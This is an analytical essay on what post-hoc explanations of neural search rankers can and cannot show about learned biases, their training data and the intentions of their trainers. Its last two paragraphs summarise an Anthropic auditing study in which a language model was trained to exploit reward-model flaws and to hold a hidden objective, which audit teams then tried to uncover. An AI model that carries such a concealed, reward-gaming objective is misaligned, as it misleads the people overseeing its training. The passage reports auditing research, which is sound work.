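Explanations have revealed biases that people weren't looking for. Bastings and colleagues cite medical image classifiers that relied on marks made by doctors, and others that recognised horses by a watermark and aeroplanes by the border of the image. They also cite BERT classifiers of film reviews that largely ignored the text if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". Du and colleagues describe work that used integrated gradients to show that language models relied on negations and function words when deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. Among rankers, the clearest case is the tolerance for a stray final "a", which Kim and colleagues noticed while reading their thesaurus. These cases show that explanations can expose unsuspected biases, but not how often they do, because when an explanation misses a bias there is usually nothing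 to report.

Explanations can be useful even if they are rarely right, as long as someone tests what they suggest. Suppose a tester collects 20 suspicious words from a ranker's explanations and replaces each in 500 passages. That takes 20,000 scores, less than twice as many as the test of car brands needed. Testing 100,000 document words the same way would take 100 million. If only one of the 20 words turns out to be a real shortcut, the explanations were wrong 95% of the time but still saved nearly all the work. Software can also help find shortcuts. For text classifiers, *DISCO* (2024) searches for rules that link a pattern in the text to a label, and its developers planted cues to check how many it recovers.

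With 20 candidate words, the tester should expect one to pass a test at the 5% level by chance even if the ranker has no preference among them. A threshold of 0.25% for each word keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. The tester could instead keep the 5% threshold and retest the passing words on new passages.

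## What explanations show about training data and the trainers' aims

Suppose a retest confirms that a ranker rewards passages for containing "certified". The developers will want to know where the preference came from, and a regulator may want to know whether somebody put it there on purpose. It is tempting to answer both questions from the explanation itself, with an argument in four steps:

1. These words explain the ranking.
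2. The ranker therefore prefers documents that contain them.
3. The ranker learned this preference from its training data.
4. The people who trained the ranker wanted the preference.

A tester can check the first two steps by editing documents and scoring them again. Edits can't settle the third step, which is a claim about the ranker's history, or the fourth, which is a claim about people. The uncertainty also compounds, so if each step had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be only a 41% chance that all four were true.

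Researchers have long hoped that explanations would help identify biases that rankers learn from their training data. Singh and Anand designed EXS partly because data-specific biases, training artefacts and query intents are hard to identify in a trained neural ranker. Fernando and colleagues also say that explanations can help identify training-data bias.

### A 2004 collection without documents from 2004

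Singh and Anand made the inference from words to training data in the case study that closes their paper on expanded queries. They explained DRMM and DESM on the same web queries. DRMM had learned both its word vectors and its scoring network from Robust04, a test collection that consists largely of news. DESM used word vectors from a 2016 copy of Wikipedia. Three of their six queries gave these words:

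| Query | DRMM | DESM |
|---|---|---|
| afghanistan flag | US, official, inscription, time, transit, dave, november | symbol, nation, flagpole, hoist, general, banner, flagstaff |
| fidel castro | havana, domestic, cuba, invest, intestine, real, medical | cuban, havana, dictator, communist, president, raul, gonzalez |
| electoral college 2008 results | president, popular, statistic, senate, nominee, gore | election, outcome, expected, 2009, 2004, following |

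Singh and Anand describe Robust04 as a news collection from 2004 and interpret the words in DRMM's explanations as reflecting that period. They say DRMM ranked documents about the United States higher for the flag query because of the American conflicts in Afghanistan in the early 2000s. They attribute "intestine" and "medical" to Fidel Castro's illness and treat "gore" as a further sign that DRMM was tied to the events of those years.

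However, 2004 is the year of the evaluation that used the collection, and the documents are older. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency that runs these evaluations, lists the contents in *TREC 2004 Robust Track* (2005) as everything on its disks 4 and 5 except the Congressional Record. According to NIST's *TREC disks 4 and 5* (2019), the remaining material comes from the Los Angeles Times (1989–1990), the Financial Times (1991–1994), the Federal Register (1994) and the Foreign Broadcast Information Service (1996).

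The newest of these documents is therefore four years older than the election in which Al Gore won the popular vote but lost the electoral college, and five years older than the American invasion of Afghanistan. Singh and Anand date Castro's handover of power to 2006 but call the illness behind it a more prominent topic in 2004. The Cuban government announced his intestinal surgery and the handover together in July 2006, but either year is at least eight years after the newest document. DRMM's word vectors and scoring network were both trained on Robust04, so no part of the model can have learned about any of these events.

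A weaker version of the claim is consistent with the dates. Robust04 contains a lot of news, so DRMM may have learned to favor pages that resemble news, whatever their year. The word "official" would fit that preference, but it would fit the Federal Register, which publishes government notices, just as well. To support even this version, Singh and Anand would have had to show that the words reflect what DRMM learned rather than the content of the pages it was ranking.

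### How "intestine" could appear without any training

Singh and Anand's method took its candidate words from the retrieved documents, which were ClueWeb09 pages from early 2009. Many pages about Castro at that time must have mentioned his operation, and pages about the electoral college would still have discussed Gore. Words about these recent events could therefore enter the explanation even if DRMM had learned nothing about the events.

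Explaining BM25 in the same way would be a simple control. BM25 has no training data, so if "intestine" also appeared in its explanation for "fidel castro", the word could not be evidence of what a ranker had been trained on. If the word appeared for DRMM but not for BM25, that would at least show its appearance depends on the ranker.

DRMM's design gives another reason for doubt, because its scoring network receives only histograms of similarities, not the words that produced them. If "surgery" is as similar as "intestine" to both "fidel" and "castro", swapping one for the other leaves the score unchanged. Training on Robust04's relevance judgements determined how the network weights different degrees of similarity, but it can't have created a preference for "intestine" in particular. Such a preference could exist only in the word vectors, which came from text written before Castro's illness.

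The case study is weak on the first two steps as well. Singh and Anand show a chart in which "intestine" is a key reason that the second-place document ranks above the fifth-place one, even though both are about medical matters. But the bars in the chart come from the simple ranker that imitates DRMM. They could have tested whether the word affects DRMM's own scores by replacing "intestine" with an unknown token in the second-place document and scoring it again. They used this kind of replacement elsewhere in the paper to filter candidate words, but they don't report whether the case study's words passed that filter. Their earlier tests also showed that the method can easily reproduce a ranking with mostly wrong words.

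Readers can also easily see what they expect in a list of seven words. Singh and Anand's invented "afghan flag" example has one list with "war", "america", "conflict", "soldier" and "defeat", and another with "pole", "mast", "hoist", "tourist", "nation" and "anthem". DESM's actual list is quite similar to the second, with "nation", "hoist" and "flagpole", which is close to "pole". DRMM's actual list has none of the five words from the first, and only "US" comes close. A reader who expects traces of a war will notice "US" in DRMM's list and pass over "dave" and "transit".

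Some words in DESM's lists would have fitted the same interpretation. Its explanation for "battles of civil war" includes "iraq", and its list for the electoral college includes the year 2004, which DRMM's does not. If the two columns had been switched by mistake, a reader could have taken these words as signs of a news collection from 2004 in the Wikipedia model.

### Data and design changed together

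Even if every listed word affected its ranker, the comparison couldn't show that the training data caused the difference between the two lists, because DRMM and DESM also calculate scores in different ways. DESM compares the query with the centre of all the document's word vectors, which should favour pages entirely about flags. DRMM counts matches for each query word separately, so a long news page that often mentions Afghanistan and a flag might score well. This difference could produce lists like these even if both rankers used identical word vectors.

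Singh and Anand accept this kind of explanation for another query. For "how to find the mean", DRMM's words were "x", "statistics", "plus" and "know", while DESM's were "actually", "say", "want" and "meant". They attribute DRMM's better handling of "mean" to its gating mechanism, which weights each query word by importance. So they attribute one difference between the two rankers to design and others to data, without a test to distinguish the two causes.

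They had nearly everything needed for such a test. They could have run each ranker with each set of word vectors:

| | Robust04 vectors | Wikipedia vectors |
|---|---|---|
| DRMM | in the case study | missing |
| DESM | missing | in the case study |

If "US" and "official" had appeared in the explanations whenever a ranker used the Robust04 vectors, the likely source would be the text used to train those vectors. If the words had kept appearing for DRMM whichever vectors it used, the cause would have to be DRMM's design or the relevance judgements. Training DRMM on another collection's judgements would help show which.

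### One ranker before and after MS MARCO

Contriever allows a cleaner comparison because Kim and colleagues tested the same dense retriever at two stages, first after training on text without relevance labels and then after further training on MS MARCO. The design stayed the same, so any difference between the two versions should come from the extra training, apart from random variation between training runs. The first two rows of the table give correlations between a retriever's scores and the relevance thesaurus. The third shows how much the correlation between BM25's scores and the retriever's increases when BM25 uses the thesaurus.

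| | Original Contriever | After MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| Car brands | 0.419 | 0.200 |
| Years after "when" | 0.422 | 0.665 |
| Gain in fidelity from the thesaurus | 0.037 | 0.084 |
| Tolerates a stray final "a" | no | yes |

The final "a" is the best evidence in the ranking literature covered here that a learned preference came from training data. A retriever that treated the letter like any other misspelling stopped doing so after training on passages in which damaged punctuation often looked like a final "a". That pattern is an obvious explanation for the change, so the link between the preference and the training data rests on much more than a suggestive word.

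TAS-B was trained on MS MARCO but lacks the quirk, so training on MS MARCO is not enough to predict it. Kim's guess that TAS-B was trained on a cleaned copy of the passages is plausible, since the search researcher Jimmy Lin had documented the garbled characters by 2021, the year TAS-B appeared. But TAS-B also learned from other rankers' scores and used a different method of choosing training examples, either of which might explain why it lacks the quirk. Training one copy of TAS-B on the damaged passages and another on the cleaned ones, with the same method, would show whether the guess is right.

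A trace is stronger evidence of its source the less often it occurs without that source. Suppose 75% of rankers trained on MS MARCO tolerate a final "a", compared with 1% of other rankers. A tester who initially saw a 50% chance that an unknown ranker had used MS MARCO would be about 99% sure after finding the quirk. Failing to find it would lower the estimate only to about 20%. If "war" appeared in the explanations of 40% of rankers trained on news and 30% of others, finding it would raise a 50% estimate that a ranker was trained on news to only 57%. Most words in an explanation are similarly weak evidence. Even the final "a" would not prove direct use of MS MARCO, because a ranker might learn it from another ranker's scores or from other text with the same encoding error.

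The results for car brands are harder to interpret. After MS MARCO training, the correlation between Contriever's order of brands and the order in the thesaurus fell from 0.419 to 0.200. This doesn't mean that training halved Contriever's preferences between brands. If MS MARCO had taught rankers the thesaurus order, one would expect the correlation to rise. But with only 29 brands, the fall could easily be due to chance. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 38% of the time, according to a rough test that treats the two correlations as coming from separate samples.

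The original Contriever had the highest brand correlation (0.419) of the five rankers that Kim and colleagues tested, even though it wasn't trained on the MS MARCO labels. General text may therefore account for some of the order of the brands, for instance because some brand names occur near "car" more often than others. The helper model behind the thesaurus also started as BERT, so it could have inherited the same associations. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the effects of MS MARCO from those of BERT's earlier training.

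For years after "when", the correlation rose from 0.422 to 0.665, as expected if the model learned the pattern from MS MARCO. But both figures come from the single question about North Carolina, and the first shows that some of the pattern existed before training on MS MARCO. A better test would be to add five to every year in a copy of MS MARCO, train the original Contriever on it, and check whether the lowest scores move from around 2015 to around 2020. If they did, the dates in MS MARCO would have to be responsible, because nothing else in the training would have changed.

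The gain in fidelity is less striking but rests on 1,000 queries and the whole thesaurus. Adding the thesaurus to BM25 brought its scores closer to those of both versions of Contriever, and the gain was more than twice as large for the version trained on MS MARCO. The gains for the other three rankers, all trained on MS MARCO, were between 0.092 and 0.096. Kim and colleagues conclude that the thesaurus can help to explain rankers with similar training data. Part of the effect may be that MS MARCO training made Contriever a better retriever, and that better retrievers' scores fit any sensible list of synonyms more closely. The gain is also measured over half a million word pairs together, so it can't be used to trace where the score for "ford" came from.

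### Gendered words and pretrained vectors

Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020), in *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?*, also changed a ranker's starting point while keeping its design fixed. They trained four neural rerankers (KNRM, MatchPyramid, PACRR and ConvKNRM, an extension of KNRM that also compares short phrases) on MS MARCO twice, once starting from GloVe vectors and once from random ones. They tested the rerankers on 1,765 queries that a majority of three crowd workers had judged free of any reference to gender. They then counted gendered words in the results, using 32 words for each gender, such as "he" and "woman".

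In the simplest version of their measure, a passage counts as male if it contains at least one of the male words and as female if it contains at least one of the female words. It can be both. For the top *t* passages of each query in a set *Q*, the bias is

$$\text{RaB}_t=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\bigl[m(d_i)-f(d_i)\bigr]$$

where $m$ and $f$ are 1 if the passage $d_i$ is male or female and 0 otherwise. If four of the top ten passages for a query contain a male word and three contain a female word, the query's value is 0.1. Over all queries, the value for BM25's top ten was 0.039, and for a BERT cross-encoder it was 0.056. On an average page of ten results, passages with male words thus outnumbered those with female words by 0.39 for BM25 and 0.56 for BERT.

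Rekabsaz and Schedl repeated the comparison with four list lengths, with word counts instead of presence, and with a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list. They report that neural rankers leaned further towards male words than BM25 in all but 4 of 96 comparisons, though their results table has five lower values and two ties. Starting from GloVe rather than random word vectors raised the male lean or left it unchanged in 53 of 64 comparisons. For MatchPyramid's top ten, GloVe raised the value from 0.040, almost the same as BM25's, to 0.047. For KNRM's top five, GloVe lowered it from 0.043 to 0.037.

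This is reasonable evidence that pretrained vectors contribute to the difference, and much better evidence of its origin than a list of words would be. But it is weaker than 53 out of 64 suggests, because the 64 comparisons come from only four pairs of rankers, each measured in sixteen overlapping ways. Rekabsaz and Schedl also report no repeated training runs. If a different random seed can change KNRM's value by 0.006, many of the differences would mean little. Nor do they have a version of BERT without pretraining, so they can't show how much of the higher BERT figure comes from pretraining.

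KNRM shows how hard it can be to trace what a ranker learned to one stage of training. Of its 109,481,411 parameters, 109,481,400 belong to word vectors, and the other eleven turn the similarities between words into a score. Training on MS MARCO adjusts the vectors too, so the same numbers reflect both GloVe and the relevance labels.

The measure also describes only the results, so it doesn't show whether particular words raise a passage's score. A neural ranker could return more passages with "he" without giving the word any weight, if the passages with the best answers happen to mention men more often. BM25 provides a comparison within the same collection, but the measure doesn't correct for the collection's own imbalance or for relevance. Changing "he" to "she" in otherwise identical passages would test whether the word itself affects the score. The typical imbalance is also probably smaller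 than the measured one, because Rekabsaz and Schedl chose their candidates from the queries with the most one-sided results.

### From a training stage to training examples

Comparing two versions of a ranker can show which stage of training produced a preference, but a stage may involve millions of texts. Training-data attribution tries to find the examples responsible. In its simplest form, a researcher removes one example, trains the ranker again and sees how the preference changes. Since nobody can afford to do this for half a million examples, researchers estimate the result instead, often with influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017. Let *g* be the difference between a ranker's scores for the same document with "guide" and with "page". The estimated change in *g* after removing training example *z* is

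$$\Delta g\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla g^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here *n* is the number of training examples, and $\nabla L(z)$ measures how the example's loss changes with small changes in each of the ranker's parameters. The gradient $\nabla g$ measures this for the score difference. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the average loss curves around the trained parameters, which determines how far those parameters would move if the example were removed.

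For example, a toy ranker might have a single parameter, the bonus for "guide", which each of 100 training examples pulls towards its own value. If the loss for each example is half the squared distance between the bonus and that value, training sets the bonus to the average of these values, say 0.5. For an example with a value of 1.5, the gradient of the loss is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, and the other two terms in the formula are both 1. The formula predicts that the bonus would fall by 0.01 without this example, close to the exact answer of 0.0101.

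For a ranker with over a hundred million parameters, $H$ would have more than 10¹⁶ entries, so software must approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is often untrue of large networks. The list of influential examples is therefore another explanation that needs testing, but it can suggest where to look. If 40 of the 50 examples that most influence the "guide" preference are how-to passages with "guide" in the first line, a researcher has a hypothesis worth retraining the model to test.

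To test this, the researcher could train the ranker five times on the full data, five times without the 3,000 how-to passages, and five times without 3,000 random passages. If the average preference for "guide" were 0.5 with the full data, 0.5 without the random passages and 0.1 without the how-to passages, the how-to passages would account for most of the preference, at least under this training recipe. The remaining 0.1 might come from BERT's earlier training. If the preference stayed at 0.5 without the how-to passages, the result would be harder to interpret, because those passages might have had no effect or the remaining data might have been enough to produce the same preference.

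Correcting the training data and retraining the ranker can both fix a bias and show where it came from. Singh and Anand imagine developers who find words from copyright messages in an explanation and correct the training data. If the retrained ranker no longer relies on those words, the developers have learned that the data was the source. Outsiders can rarely retrain a ranker or trace its biases to training examples, because both require the training data.

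### Accident, neglect and design

Suppose three companies train a cross-encoder on MS MARCO with the same code, random seed and hardware, and all three are missing the non-relevant passages that contain "certified". At the first company, a faulty script deleted them. At the second, an engineer noticed the gap but didn't fix it because the ranking measures looked fine. The third company sells certificates and removed the passages on purpose. All three get identical rankers. A post-hoc explanation depends only on the ranker and the texts used to probe it, so any method will give the same explanation for all three.

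Better explanation methods can't overcome this limit. The companies differ in who knew about the gap, when they knew, and what they did about it, not in their rankers or training data. Even perfect attribution would therefore lead to the same missing passages for each company.

A preference can still make one account of its origin more plausible than another. If a shopping site's ranker favours the owner's brand over 28 competitors, accident looks less likely than if it favours a random brand, because chance alone would put the owner's brand first only one time in 29. But this reasoning depends on knowing who owns the site, which no explanation of the ranker will reveal. The preference could also have an innocent cause. Customers may click on the site's own brand more often, and a ranker trained on those clicks would learn to favour it even if nobody asked for that.

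There is good evidence that some rankers learned the stray final "a" from MS MARCO, but almost no chance that anybody wanted them to, so the third step can hold when the fourth does not. It is also unclear whose aims would count, because Stanford researchers made GloVe, Google trained BERT, Microsoft assembled MS MARCO, and other developers combined these parts into rankers. A preference may come from a decision that one group made for its own reasons years before another group built a search engine on the result.

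Records can supply some of the information missing from the ranker. A history of changes to the data would show whether a script or a person removed the "certified" passages, and perhaps whether anyone commented on the removal. The training objective mostly shows what the trainers rewarded. If its code adds a bonus for one brand, that is strong evidence that the bias was intended. A loss that only rewards agreement with relevance labels is consistent with all three companies, since the third could build its preference into the data without changing the code. Labelling instructions can reveal more, for example if annotators were told to treat certified sellers as more relevant.

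Decisions made after training are also evidence about the developers' aims. Suppose that the developers measured the effect of "certified" in March, learned in April that restoring the passages would remove it without lowering ranking quality, and released the old ranker in May. Even if the preference began as an accident, they had accepted it by May, though accepting a side effect is different from aiming for it. Retraining can show how the alternatives would have affected ranking quality, but not whether the developers knew about them.

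A 2025 experiment with a language model suggests how much access people may need to investigate trainers' aims. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, researchers at Anthropic taught a model about supposed flaws in reward models, which grade a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those flaws, and it also exploited others that the training had not rewarded. Four teams who didn't know about this examined the model for worrying behaviour and its causes. Three teams had access to the model's parameters and training data, and all three uncovered the hidden objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

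With four teams, the difference might be due to skill or luck as well as access. The teams were also looking for an objective the model had learned, not for what its trainers intended. The two matched here because the researchers had designed the training to produce that objective, and they could tell each team afterwards whether its answer was right. An auditor who suspects that a search company wanted its ranker to favour "certified" would need the same kind of confirmation from the company's records or the people who made the decision.
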